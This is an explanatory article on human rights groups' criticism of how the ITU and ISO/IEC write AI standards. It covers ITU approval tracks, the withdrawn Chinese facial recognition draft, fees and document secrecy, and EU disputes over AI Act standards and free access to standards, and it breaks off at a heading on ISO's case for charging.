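# Civil society and human rights criticism of how the ITU and ISO make AI standards

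## How do the ITU and ISO write AI standards, and how can a standard affect human rights?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write technical standards for artificial intelligence that companies and governments use worldwide. The ITU is a United Nations agency whose core members are states. ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, one per country, and does much of its AI work jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their AI standards cover, for example, how to test a large model or how a company should manage the AI systems it runs. When the three bodies and several partners opened a shared database in July 2025, it covered more than 700 AI standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025).

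Human rights organisations have objected to this work for several years. They argue that some ITU drafts, such as those on facial recognition, could make surveillance easier, that governments dominate the ITU's procedures, and that ISO drafts standards in private and then charges for copies. Article 19, based in London, campaigns for freedom of expression and is named after the article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that protects it. Access Now defends digital rights internationally. Global Partners Digital, also in London, presses governments to build human rights into their digital policies. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2023) works mainly in the United States and the European Union, and joined its first web standards body in 1997. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) advises other groups on how to get into the ITU.

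The UN human rights office (OHCHR) shares many of these concerns, but it is an official body, not a civil society group. It wrote its 2023 report on technical standards at the request of the Human Rights Council, whose members are states. The office also works with civil society groups, so its agreement with them is not quite independent confirmation. For example, CDT and the office jointly hosted the session that opened the consultation for that report, as a CDT employee recounts in IETF's *UN Report Calls for New Era for Digital Governance* (2024).

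### How an ITU standard comes about

OHCHR's *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023) defines a technical standard, roughly, as an agreed, documented and repeatable way of doing something, and adds that compliance is usually voluntary. The ITU's standards, called Recommendations, come from its standardization sector, ITU-T, where committees called study groups draft them.

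Recommendation F.748.46, for example, covers AI agents (systems that use a large pre-trained model to carry out tasks). By ITU's dates, it took just under nine months from entering the work programme in June 2024 to approval on 16 March 2025. The work programme entry, ITU's *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (2025), lists three supporting members: China's industry ministry, the state-owned operator China Telecom and an AI research institute in Nanjing. Six named editors handled the text. The study group gave its "consent", meaning that it considered the draft mature, on 24 January 2025.

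F.748.46 went through ITU-T's alternative approval process, the quicker of its two tracks. ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023) contains the procedure, and the edition that ITU (2024) approved the following January left it unchanged. After consent, any member state or sector member (a company or other organisation with full membership of ITU-T) can comment during a four-week "last call". If nobody reports anything more serious than a typing error, the draft becomes a Recommendation without a vote. F.748.46 has the status code "A", which, according to ITU's *About AAP*, means the text was approved as it stood during last call.

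A draft that receives substantive comments is revised, then goes to either a further three-week review or a study group meeting. At the meeting, participants try to reach unopposed agreement. If they can't, the draft still passes unless more than one of the member states present opposes it.

Drafts with policy or regulatory implications should take a slower track, the traditional approval process, for which ITU (2024) sets these steps:

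1. The study group determines that the draft is ready, and the head of ITU-T's secretariat asks member states whether the group may consider it for approval. Only states may answer.
2. At least 70% of the replies must be in favour. If no state replies, the draft goes ahead anyway.
3. At the meeting, the decision of the state delegations must be unopposed.

Outside the fast track, one government's objection can stop a text. If a fast-track draft reaches a study group meeting, any state present can declare that the draft has policy or regulatory implications, which can move it off the fast track.

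Study groups' choices between the fast and slow tracks are not always intuitive. F.748.77, a framework for assessing foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks), took the fast track. It spent more than two years in the work programme, then went from consent to approval in 58 days, according to the dates in ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025). A glossary, ITU's *Terms and definitions related to AI agents in future networks*, is on the slow track, with a target of late 2027.

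CDT argues that ITU-T standards are not consensus-driven, because only states can vote on them, while OHCHR writes that they need consensus among member states. Neither description quite fits the fast track, where a draft can pass if everyone stays silent. States hold the formal power, but much of their everyday influence probably comes earlier, when ministries and state-owned companies propose and draft standards.

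Companies that join the ITU as sector members can do most of what states do. According to ITU's *Membership categories*, sector members may attend every study group, submit proposals, chair groups and take part in final decisions, except for the states-only step described above. Associates pay less but may join only one study group, while universities may join all of them. Neither takes part in the final decision.

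The public can download finished ITU Recommendations, but generally only members with an ITU account can read drafts, proposals and meeting reports. ECNL (2025) points out that a rights group must be a member to have a formal say in a study group. Both the membership fees and the group's home government can make joining difficult.

### How an ISO standard comes about

Each member country is represented in ISO by a single national body, which may be public or private, and the IEC works the same way. The two organisations write AI standards together in a committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its use of AI.

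Suppose a national body proposes a new AI standard to SC 42 today. The project would run under a rulebook that took effect in October 2026 and, for the first time, gives ISO and the IEC a single set of procedures, as ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026) announced. In that rulebook, ISO/IEC (2026) lay out this sequence:

| Stage | Document |
|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item |
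| Proposal | New work item proposal |
| Preparatory | Working draft |
| Committee | Committee draft |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft |
| Approval | Final draft International Standard |
| Publication | International Standard |

Experts, most of them from national bodies, write the early drafts in a working group. Countries then comment and vote on the later drafts, and in joint committees such as SC 42 each country has one vote. The rules tie consensus to resolving substantial objections, and they allow appeals. A project lapses automatically if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, unless it gets a single extension of up to a year.

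A rights group in Brazil that wanted to change a sentence in an SC 42 draft would go to the Brazilian standards body and try to join the mirror committee, the national committee that forms Brazil's position. If the group persuaded the committee, it would still depend on the Brazilian delegation to persuade the other countries' delegations. How easily a group can join a mirror committee depends on the national body.

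International non-profit organisations can also take part by applying for "liaison" status, which lets them comment and send experts to working groups but not vote. For the most useful category, an organisation's members must span the world or a broad region, and two-thirds of the voting countries on the committee must approve the application. The ISO or IEC secretariat also consults the national body of the country where the applicant has its headquarters. A liaison organisation can expect the committee to treat its comments like those of a country.

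For the May 2026 meeting of JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed three outside liaison bodies: the European Commission, the industry association Ecma International and ITU-T. None of them is a rights group, though SC 42 has liaisons of its own. The list also included 25 participating countries, two of them African. ISO's president said in July 2025 that developing countries made up a third of SC 42's membership.

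Drafts circulate among national bodies, their experts and the liaison organisations. ISO normally sells the finished text.

### Why a voluntary standard binds in practice

F.748.46 and ISO/IEC 42001 are not binding in themselves, but companies can come under pressure to follow them, most obviously from buyers. Once a ministry or a hospital writes a standard into a tender, every company that wants the contract has to meet it. Competition has a similar effect even when no tender requires the standard. If customers expect products to work together, or rivals advertise their certificates, a firm that ignores the standard is at a disadvantage. OHCHR describes standards as the guidance that firms need in order to compete.

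The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where they exist, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A country can still adopt stricter rules than those in an ISO standard, but it may have to defend them.

Much then depends on which standards count as "international". The WTO's committee on the subject has six principles for deciding this, including transparency, openness and consensus. OHCHR writes that in practice the WTO's concept covers only ISO, the IEC and the ITU, and cites criticism that this is too narrow. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium, which wrote much of the internet's technical basis, let the general public take part. If OHCHR's reading is right, trade law gives the most weight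 to bodies that are harder for rights groups to enter.

Finally, a legislature can pass a law in general terms and leave the details to a standards body. The EU does this through harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The EU's AI Act relies on this mechanism for high-risk systems, and the European bodies that write the standards can adopt ISO/IEC texts as their own. A company may still prove compliance another way, but that means more work and less certainty. OHCHR worries that this system moves decisions that affect rights from elected parliaments to unelected committees.

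### How a design choice reaches a right

OHCHR's clearest examples come from the internet rather than AI. HTTP, the original protocol for web pages, had no built-in encryption, so anyone along the route, such as an internet provider or an intelligence agency, could read or alter the traffic. According to OHCHR, this weakness contributed to the rise of mass surveillance programmes, and interception can also expose dissidents or help a stalker.

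After revelations about those programmes, engineers pushed hard for encryption. Most web services now use HTTPS, which sends the same traffic through an encrypted channel. OHCHR credits the change with large benefits for privacy and security, and for people who bank or see a doctor online. Police forces complain that it hampers investigations. The ITU contributed to the change, since HTTPS relies on an ITU-T Recommendation, X.509, for the format of the certificates used to verify a website's identity.

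The domain name system shows how a standard can harm human rights. It translates a name that people can remember into the numerical address that a computer needs. A government can easily block a site it dislikes by ordering internet providers to return no address, or a false one, so that most users never reach the page. Engineers built the system to find websites, but censors now use this lookup step as one of their main ways to block them. A later standard helps a little. In 2015 the IETF introduced error code 451, which indicates that a page is unavailable for legal reasons, so that people can at least see the blocking and contest it.

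Applying this to AI is partly inference. AI standards often specify what to measure rather than how data travels. *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, a summary of F.748.77 by the civil society project CADE, lists the standard's main dimensions of assessment as functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and real-world applicability. It mentions bias only in saying that testing tools should not be biased toward particular models or technologies. If the summary is complete, a model could do well on every listed dimension without anyone checking whether it treats women or minorities worse. Standards can also require such checks. OHCHR mentions a standard on algorithmic bias from the engineers' association IEEE, and ISO has one on privacy by design in consumer products.

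### Who owes what under human rights law

States have the heaviest duties because they have signed the treaties. According to OHCHR, a government must not propose or support a standard that would probably lead to arbitrary interference with privacy. It must check whether a draft conflicts with its treaty obligations, and refuse to adopt the draft if it does. If a standard that breaches human rights law is adopted anyway, the state must disregard it and may not force companies to apply it. A state keeps all these duties even when it hands regulatory work to a standards body.

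The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, set out a "responsibility" for companies to respect human rights, but they are not a legally binding treaty. The main tool is human rights due diligence, a continuing process of identifying, preventing, mitigating and accounting for harm. OHCHR applies this process to standards work too, so a company that sends engineers to a study group should ask what harm the draft standard could do, consult the people it might affect, and avoid backing it if it could become a basis for abuse.

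OHCHR's argument is weaker when applied to the standards bodies themselves. It holds that they have a responsibility not to let their standards facilitate violations. It derives this responsibility directly from the Guiding Principles for industry consortia, and for other standards bodies when they act as businesses. This reasoning seems to fit ISO reasonably well because ISO sells its standards, although some of its members are public bodies. For the ITU, OHCHR relies mostly on the human rights obligations of member states, which still apply in ITU meetings. It adds that human rights are a core purpose of the UN, and that the ITU's strategic plan for 2020–2023 recognised their "overarching pre-eminence". It does not cite a treaty obligation that anyone could enforce directly against ITU-T.

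## What do rights groups object to at the ITU?

### The facial recognition draft

The best-known complaint about the ITU stems from documents leaked in late 2019. Based on these documents, the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards* reported that ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and other Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles.

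The facial recognition draft would require systems to store people's features in a database. According to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*, these included race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars. The drafters suggested that police could use the systems to check people in public places and employers could use them to confirm attendance. Police could also compare a national list of fugitives with a database of local residents to find those in hiding.

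Human rights lawyers objected that this was policy presented as engineering. A specification for a camera system might set image quality or record format. Advice on whom the police should look for and a requirement to record race go well beyond that. The fear was ethnic profiling, since China was already using facial recognition against the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang.

Mehwish Ansari of Article 19 also objected that the field was not mature enough for standards and that ITU standards meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present." The ITU department that runs the study groups more or less conceded the second point, stating that civil society and consumer groups rarely attend. Its statement appears in *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights*, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think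 tank, submitted to the inquiry behind OHCHR's 2023 report.

Critics also complained that companies were writing their own products into the standards. Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019) reported that a smart street light standard proposed by ZTE and China Mobile reflected ZTE's own design, including an option to put video monitoring on lampposts. The comparison came from one unnamed person who worked closely with the ITU. Companies try to get their own designs adopted at every standards body, so the similarity is mostly a commercial matter. The cameras make it a human rights matter, and the ITU's public summary of the standard doesn't mention them. ITU's *Requirements and functional architecture of smart street light service* (2019) lists the benefits as lower energy use, easier maintenance and better municipal services.

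### Which drafts became Recommendations

The ITU adopted the street light standard but never adopted the facial recognition draft, whose working code was almost certainly F.FRAVSReqs. (The title, dates and proposers all match the press reports.)

| Text | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Y.4458 | Smart street lights | Approved 6 June 2019 |
| F.743 | Video surveillance services | Approved 29 November 2019 |
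| F.735.1 | Software-defined cameras | Consent in mid-2020 |
| F.743.11 | Video surveillance with mobile premises units | Consent in mid-2020 |
| F.FRAVSReqs | Facial recognition in visual surveillance | Dropped April 2021 |
| F.743.19 | Intelligent surveillance cameras | Published by March 2023 |

The facial recognition draft entered the work programme in November 2017. In June 2018, ZTE, China Telecom and two Chinese research institutions proposed four clauses for it, according to ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2018). When the story was published, the draft was due to be finished within weeks and then go through the fast approval track.

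Governments then intervened. According to the dates in ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), the study group moved the draft to the slower track in March 2020 and confirmed the move in June. Fourteen European states and the EU had asked for the switch in a June contribution, ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2020). At that summer's meeting the experts could not agree what to do with the draft, and ITU (2020) invited further proposals. In April 2021, ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021), a proposal from 19 European states and the EU, called for ending the work. The United Kingdom separately asked the group to delete it, and the group agreed to stop.

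The leak may well be why the draft left the fast track about four months later. But only ITU account holders can open the European proposals, so the public can see who signed them but not what they argued. The list of signatories would have been the same whether they were motivated by concern for human rights or by rivalry with Chinese suppliers.

States stopped this draft, and the approval rules made that easy, which also complicates the view that state power is the problem at the ITU. The draft nearly escaped attention, since it had been in the work programme for two years before the newspaper story.

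Work on other surveillance standards continued. The mid-2020 meeting deadlocked over facial recognition but completed the two camera standards dated to that summer in the table. At the April 2021 meeting, China Mobile, China Telecom and Huawei proposed new work on intelligent surveillance cameras. A Recommendation with almost the same title followed, *Requirements for intelligent surveillance cameras in intelligent video surveillance systems*. Of the last 50 of the meeting's 105 contributions, twelve went to the group on video surveillance (ITU, 2021). Ten of these came from Chinese companies, universities and public bodies, and the other two were the European and British requests to drop the facial recognition draft.

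There is much less evidence that governments have adopted these texts. The Financial Times, citing experts, reported that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. Richard Wingfield, then head of legal at Global Partners Digital, told the newspaper that African states tend to follow China and the ITU because they lack the resources to write standards themselves. Both claims are plausible but general, and neither Engadget nor Biometric Update names a government that put one of these Recommendations into a law or a tender. Biometric Update reports that Uganda bought Huawei cameras with facial recognition, but the ITU draft was still unfinished at the time, so the purchase mainly shows that a government can buy this technology without an ITU standard.

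### Deep packet inspection and New IP

Rights groups had made much the same complaint in 2012, when the ITU approved Y.2770, a standard for deep packet inspection. In deep packet inspection, network equipment examines the content of internet traffic as well as its destination. Operators can use this to manage congestion, but governments can also use it to read or block messages. According to ITIF, the standard includes an option for inspecting encrypted traffic and barely acknowledges the risk to privacy. Citing criticism that CDT published at the time, ITIF also objects that outside technical experts and advocates could not see the draft. ITIF says it is unclear who uses the standard.

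In 2019, Huawei officials put forward a more ambitious proposal called "New IP", a new, centralised design for the internet that would have given equipment vendors and states a gatekeeping role. According to ITIF, China first wanted the ITU's Asian countries to present the initiative jointly, and when they could not agree, it got Malaysia to lead. It also used technology projects to win support in Africa. The US government acted late, after companies had alerted it, and then worked with the EU and others to defeat the plan. ITIF says the ITU itself did not push back.

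### ITIF's reply

ITIF accepts that the facial recognition draft and New IP were dangerous, but argues that hundreds of standards bodies produce tens of thousands of standards without trouble. It says OHCHR should therefore concentrate on a few bad proposals and on the ITU, where they arise.

ITIF mainly argues that standards aren't laws. Governments regulate technology through legislation, so people worried about facial recognition should lobby legislators. If China did get a standard for ethnic profiling through the ITU, the United States and Britain could refuse to use it. Companies would then ignore it, knowing that important markets did not accept it.

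This argument holds for companies that sell mainly in Western markets. But the Financial Times was describing Chinese companies' sales of surveillance equipment to developing countries, for which American approval may not matter much. Buyers can also require a voluntary standard in a tender. ITIF makes a stronger point when it says that governments impose their own values through domestic law, whatever the standards bodies do. China, for example, used facial recognition in Xinjiang and did not need the ITU's permission to do so.

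The think tank also argues that the ITU attracts such proposals because only states can vote and drafts are closed, which lets authoritarian states push texts that would be rejected under scrutiny elsewhere. It contrasts the ITU with bodies it considers more open, including ISO, though rights groups would dispute that description of ISO. The facial recognition case only partly fits this explanation, because companies and research institutions wrote the clauses and governments ended the work. Members of national delegations told the Financial Times that companies were increasingly writing the ITU's standards. However, China Telecom is state-owned, and ITIF argues that Beijing can coordinate its companies' standards work in a way that no other government can.

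ITIF also warns rights groups that people who make "broad, rhetorical points about human rights" will not influence a technical meeting. That is probably good advice for someone commenting on a video codec, but it applies less well to the facial recognition draft. The objectionable parts of that draft were a field for race and a list of police uses, and people can object to those without engineering training.

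### The cost of joining, and who approves it

ECNL notes that the ITU has no special status for civil society organisations and no staff member dedicated to working with them, unlike ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names.

Full ITU-T membership, as a sector member, costs most organisations 31,800 Swiss francs a year, a price unchanged since at least 2019. ITU's *Terms & Conditions* for 2019–2023 set the minimum at half a "contributory unit", which was worth 63,600 francs, and ITU kept the unit at that value for 2026 and 2027.

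The ITU's current price list includes several discounts, but none for non-profits as such. New sector members pay 3,975 francs if they come from countries with an annual income per person below 2,000 US dollars, so a rights group in Brazil would not qualify. It could become an associate, with limited rights, for 10,600 francs. The cheaper associate rates are for small and medium-sized businesses. Universities pay 3,975 francs, or half that in developing countries, so working through a sympathetic academic may be the cheapest way for a rights group to take part.

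International non-profits can ask the ITU Council to waive the fee. Under ITU's *Exemption from payment of Membership fees for organizations of an international character*, an applicant must meet all of these conditions:

- It deals with telecommunications.
- It is a legally recognised non-profit, and the members it represents are non-profits too.
- It has significant membership and activities in several member states.
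- It lets the ITU attend its meetings free of charge, with the same rights as its own members.
- It gives the ITU access to relevant documents, including those reserved for its members.

These conditions suit an international federation better than a campaigning group. A group that works in only one country fails the third condition, and one with staff and donors but no member organisations may struggle to meet the second. The Council, which consists of governments, makes the decision.

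Besides the fees, government approval can be an obstacle to joining. According to *Your Gateway to Shaping the Future of Global Radio Spectrum Management*, the joining instructions for the ITU's radio sector, the ITU sends each application to the government of the country where the applicant is based, for review and approval. The radio sector charges the same fees as ITU-T, and ECNL's warning about home governments suggests applicants to ITU-T face a similar check. A group that criticises its government's surveillance may therefore need that government's consent to join a body that writes surveillance standards.

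The usual alternative to paying for membership is a seat in a national delegation, but the government chooses its delegates and decides what they may say. This can work well for groups whose government is friendly to them. It helps little in other countries, which are often the ones where surveillance is worst.

Non-profits do sometimes take part in the ITU's work. G3ict, which promotes accessible technology for people with disabilities, submitted at least three contributions to the April 2021 meeting. Its proposals concerned features such as captioned telephone calls. The ITU already wanted standards on that subject, so G3ict had an easier task than a group opposing a draft that powerful members want.

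### Documents the public cannot read

ITU members decided in 2014 to draw up a formal policy on public access to the organization's documents. It has applied since January 2017, provisionally until members approved it in full in 2018. Article 19 (2019) compared the policy and its procedures with international norms on the right to information and found three main faults.

The first objection concerns the ITU's grounds for secrecy. Its policy lets it withhold anything whose release "might cause potential harm to a legitimate private or public interest". The policy gives examples, such as commercial information and legal matters, but the list is open-ended. Some of the examples are also very broad. The privacy exemption, for instance, covers all information about how the ITU selects its staff. International norms would require the ITU to weigh possible harm against the public's interest in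 knowing, but Article 19 found no such test in the policy.

The second objection is that whoever submits a document, usually a government or a company, decides whether it is sensitive. The submitter need not give a reason, and if it has blacked out even one word, the ITU withholds the whole document. Nobody can appeal, whereas the World Bank and the UN Development Programme each have internal reviews and independent appeal panels.

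The third matters most for AI standards. The policy leaves out members' proposals, drafts and working papers for standards. Article 19 argues that publishing only the final text is not enough, because by then it is too late to change. People also can't find out what their own government proposed on their behalf.

Article 19 welcomed one change in the 2018 version of the policy, which opened up documents submitted to ITU conferences, the Council and advisory groups, subject to the same exemptions. The organisation studied the written rules and did not file test requests, so its study shows how much the ITU may withhold, but not how often it does so. The policy excludes draft standards altogether, so this limitation hardly matters for them.

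Both the draft facial recognition standard and the European proposal to abandon it are closed to the public, so European citizens cannot read their own governments' case against a surveillance standard. The ITU's highest decision-making body, the four-yearly Plenipotentiary Conference, met in Doha in November 2026. The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on the closing day, but only for authorised users, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

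### Does AI policy belong at the ITU?

Some critics would rather keep certain subjects out of the ITU than make it more open. ITIF takes this view of the internet's design, which it considers outside the ITU's jurisdiction, and accuses China of seeking out a forum where governments decide. Before the Doha conference, the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the internet's development, also opposed moving work on internet architecture and identifiers to the ITU from the bodies that already do it.

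The United States wanted to rewrite Resolution 214, the ITU's resolution on AI, to bar work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. It also wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and remove references to shared concerns. The governments in Doha later made AI standards for security and interoperability a priority, which they could have done whether or not the American proposal succeeded.

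Rights groups have reason to be wary of such a ban. It might help keep lists of recommended police uses out of future drafts, but it could also give members a reason to reject human rights checks as "ethics" while leaving them free to write technical requirements for cameras. Much of the harm OHCHR describes comes from technical choices of that kind.

There is also a case for the ITU. The Financial Times pointed out that European and North American companies dominate the IETF, the IEEE and the mobile standards group 3GPP, while companies from other regions tend to drive the ITU's work. A 2018 report by the think tank New America traced China's interest in standards to a long-standing feeling that it had no say when others wrote the internet's rules. Many poorer countries could make the same complaint. Each of the ITU's 194 member states has the same formal standing, whatever the size of its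 technology industry. Wingfield's remark about resources is the obvious reply, since an equal vote is worth less to a government that can't afford to write or study the drafts.

Critics can also hold the ITU to the public commitments it has made as a UN agency. Article 19 argues that international organisations performing public functions should be as open to scrutiny as states, and quotes the ITU's strategic plan, which lists transparency as a core value. This argument would be harder to make against a private industry consortium.

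The ITU publishes its finished texts for free, including surveillance standards such as F.743, *Requirements and service description for video surveillance* (2019). By contrast, a group that wants to criticise a finished ISO standard normally has to buy a copy.

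## Why do critics object to ISO's closed drafting and paid standards?

Critics of ISO complain that outsiders can't see its drafts, its minutes or the names of participants. They also object that a rights group can take part only through a national standards body or with liaison status, and that finished standards cost money. These objections matter more because some laws rely on ISO standards. Much of the best evidence comes from the European Union, where a dispute over standards for the AI Act has made officials explain how the drafting works.

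### Drafts, minutes and names

OHCHR argues, about standards bodies in general, that people who can't see working documents, minutes and participant lists can't tell why a committee chose an approach or whose interests were involved. The best-documented case of closed drafting is JTC 21, the joint committee in which two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the AI Act's harmonised standards. It is a reasonable guide to ISO's practices because CEN and CENELEC follow the ISO/IEC copyright policy and keep the committee's files on a platform that CEN and ISO own.

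In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, asked the European Commission where JTC 21's experts worked and requested one working group's agendas and minutes. The department responsible replied in August that it held none of this. By then the Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Commission added in its February 2026 answer to the Ombudsman that the platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Committee members therefore can't use it to find out where their colleagues work.

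CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies that take part. Under their code of conduct, participants who use meeting information that isn't in the official minutes may not reveal other participants' identities or employers without consent. The European Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, reports that the Commission gave data protection and copyright as its reasons for not sharing minutes with the public. Neither reason seems to rule out publishing a list of the companies and organisations that sent experts.

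The Observatory also says that large technology companies dominate JTC 21. The European Commission replied that, in a 2025 survey of the committee, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. If that's right, the accusation is overstated, but the public can't check the survey results because they are on the same closed platform. An "independent" may also be a consultant with corporate clients. The Observatory wants consultants to disclose whom they represent.

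Outsiders do get one chance to review a draft. When it is ready, CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry through their national members, and anyone can comment before the formal vote. JTC 21 also has a public website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers, which CEN and CENELEC say is more than they usually provide.

### Trying to change ISO/IEC 42001

To find out how ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, treats people harmed by an AI system, a five-person digital rights group in Brazil would first have to buy the text. A copy of a standard like this typically costs in the low hundreds of Swiss francs, which most groups can afford. Because ISO holds the copyright, the group also couldn't simply post the standard online so that readers could check its criticism.

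Changing the text is harder. It is already final, so the group must wait for a revision or turn to a newer project. Liaison status is out of reach for an organisation that works in one country. That leaves the Brazilian mirror committee, and the attempt can fail at several points:

1. The national standards body may refuse the group a seat or charge for one.
2. The other members of the mirror committee may reject its comment.
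3. The committee may accept the comment, but the Brazilian delegation may not press it.
4. Other countries may vote it down.

Staff time probably costs a group far more than buying the text. For illustration, if one employee spent a day a week on a project for the three years that ISO normally allows for drafting, that would take about 140 working days, or 4% of the whole group's time. A group could do less by commenting once on a late draft. But OHCHR reports that standards meetings often take up many weeks a year, that travel is expensive, and that many organisations have to hire experts to represent them. The discussions are also in highly technical English. A small group may struggle to follow even one of the hundreds of projects that a large company can follow in parallel.

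ISO can fairly answer that national bodies are free to open their mirror committees to rights groups, and that international organisations can apply for liaison status. The ITU secretariat's *Comparative study* (2025), which covers human rights at several standards bodies, found that civil society can formally take part in ISO through liaisons, but that such participation "remains limited in practice". The study draws on documents and on conversations with staff and experts at the organisations. It gives no count of rights groups, so its finding supports the critics but doesn't show how large the problem is.

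The same study suggests that groups face difficulties even after they get in. ISO's experts often regard talk of human rights as "too political", and national bodies differ widely in their approach. Even if a mirror committee in Brazil welcomed the group, its proposal could still meet hostility elsewhere.

Participation can work better when the stakes are high enough. Besides four EU-funded organisations, the European Commission names three groups as active in JTC 21: the children's rights group 5Rights, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and Equinet, a network of public equality bodies. Equinet has liaison status there, and liaison rules suit federations like it that have members across Europe.

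### Why the AI Act raises the stakes

Harmonised standards are formally voluntary, but the European Ombudsman wrote that following one can in practice be the only way for a firm to show that its product complies with EU law. She noted that CEN and CENELEC will have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk AI systems in ways that protect fundamental rights. Legislators normally make such choices in public.

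Corporate Europe Observatory bases its legal argument on James Elliott Construction, a 2016 case in which the EU Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Observatory concludes that drafting them should be as open as lawmaking is expected to be. It wants JTC 21 to publish minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, much as the Commission's expert groups must.

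The European Commission replies that it keeps control of the standards because it commissions them and decides whether to cite them in the EU's Official Journal. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen reviewed all the drafts and found several problems. The European Parliament and member states can object after a standard is cited. But the Commission says it has no power to dictate technical content if a standard meets the legal requirements.

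The Commission also rejects the comparison with its expert groups, because their rules on conflicts of interest would exclude the companies that build AI systems and much of the necessary expertise. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but a weaker response to the demand for disclosure. On disclosure, the Commission says only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

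ISO/IEC 42001 provides some evidence for the Commission's side. The Commission considered whether the standard could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and decided that it couldn't. It concluded that the two texts differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO management standards usually treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. So ISO/IEC texts don't automatically become part of EU law. JTC 21 is writing a separate quality management standard. As of February 2026, the Commission had cited no harmonised standard for the AI Act, and the work was running late.

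The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration by the Commission. She accepted that it had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their work before approving it. But she also urged it to use its existing means to make their procedures more transparent, and added several suggestions. Her call for more transparency partly supports the Observatory's view that the process is too closed.

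### What the EU court has decided about free access

The main ruling on paid standards is *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, of 5 March 2024. Two non-profits had used the EU's regulation on public access to documents to request four harmonised standards from the Commission, which refused. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal, holding that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because their legal effects make them part of EU law.

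The court case was about a refusal to release four documents on request, but people on both sides have overstated the ruling. The applicants' lawyers said it would "require a full reset of the European Standardisation System", according to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024). The ITU study states that harmonised standards must now be "freely accessible to the public", which sounds like a duty to publish them all.

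CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stresses that the judgment "does not call into question" the standards bodies' copyright. That is accurate, but the Court didn't endorse the copyright either. It left the question undecided, although the Advocate General, who advises the Court, had proposed that harmonised standards should have no copyright protection at all. Someone who obtains a standard under the ruling therefore can't assume a right to republish it.

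In an April 2026 letter to the European Commission, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court also took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission argues that the ruling doesn't cover drafts either, because a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it. Before then, it says, it must refuse access to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. On this reading, a rights group can get the text for free only after the best time to change it has passed.

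A second judgment, on 21 April 2026, directly concerned ISO standards. A Dutch foundation that works against youth smoking had asked the national product safety authority to enforce the EU's limits on cigarette emissions. According to the product-safety company IBF Solutions, the directive that sets those limits relies on ISO methods to measure emissions. Readers therefore need the ISO texts to know what the law requires. Clarke-Williams (2026) reported in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* that the Court ruled that people and organisations affected by a law must have free access to certain standards built into it, even where intellectual property rights protect them, and that the EU is responsible for the costs. CEN and CENELEC again emphasised that the Court hadn't ruled on copyright, in *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach*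 (2026).

In December 2024, ISO and the IEC asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision that September to release some of their international standards to people who had requested them. According to the court's official notice of the case, *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025), they argue that the March 2024 ruling covered only European harmonised standards, that the Commission failed to consult them, and that it took their property without fair compensation. They also object that the decision would give the texts to anyone in the world, including people not subject to EU law. The case appears to be still pending in early December 2026. The April judgment probably weakens the first argument where EU legislation depends on an ISO text, but it doesn't settle the others.

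None of this gives the Brazilian group a free copy of ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission has rejected the standard for Article 17, so the group can't use that article to argue that the standard is part of EU law.

### ISO's case for charging

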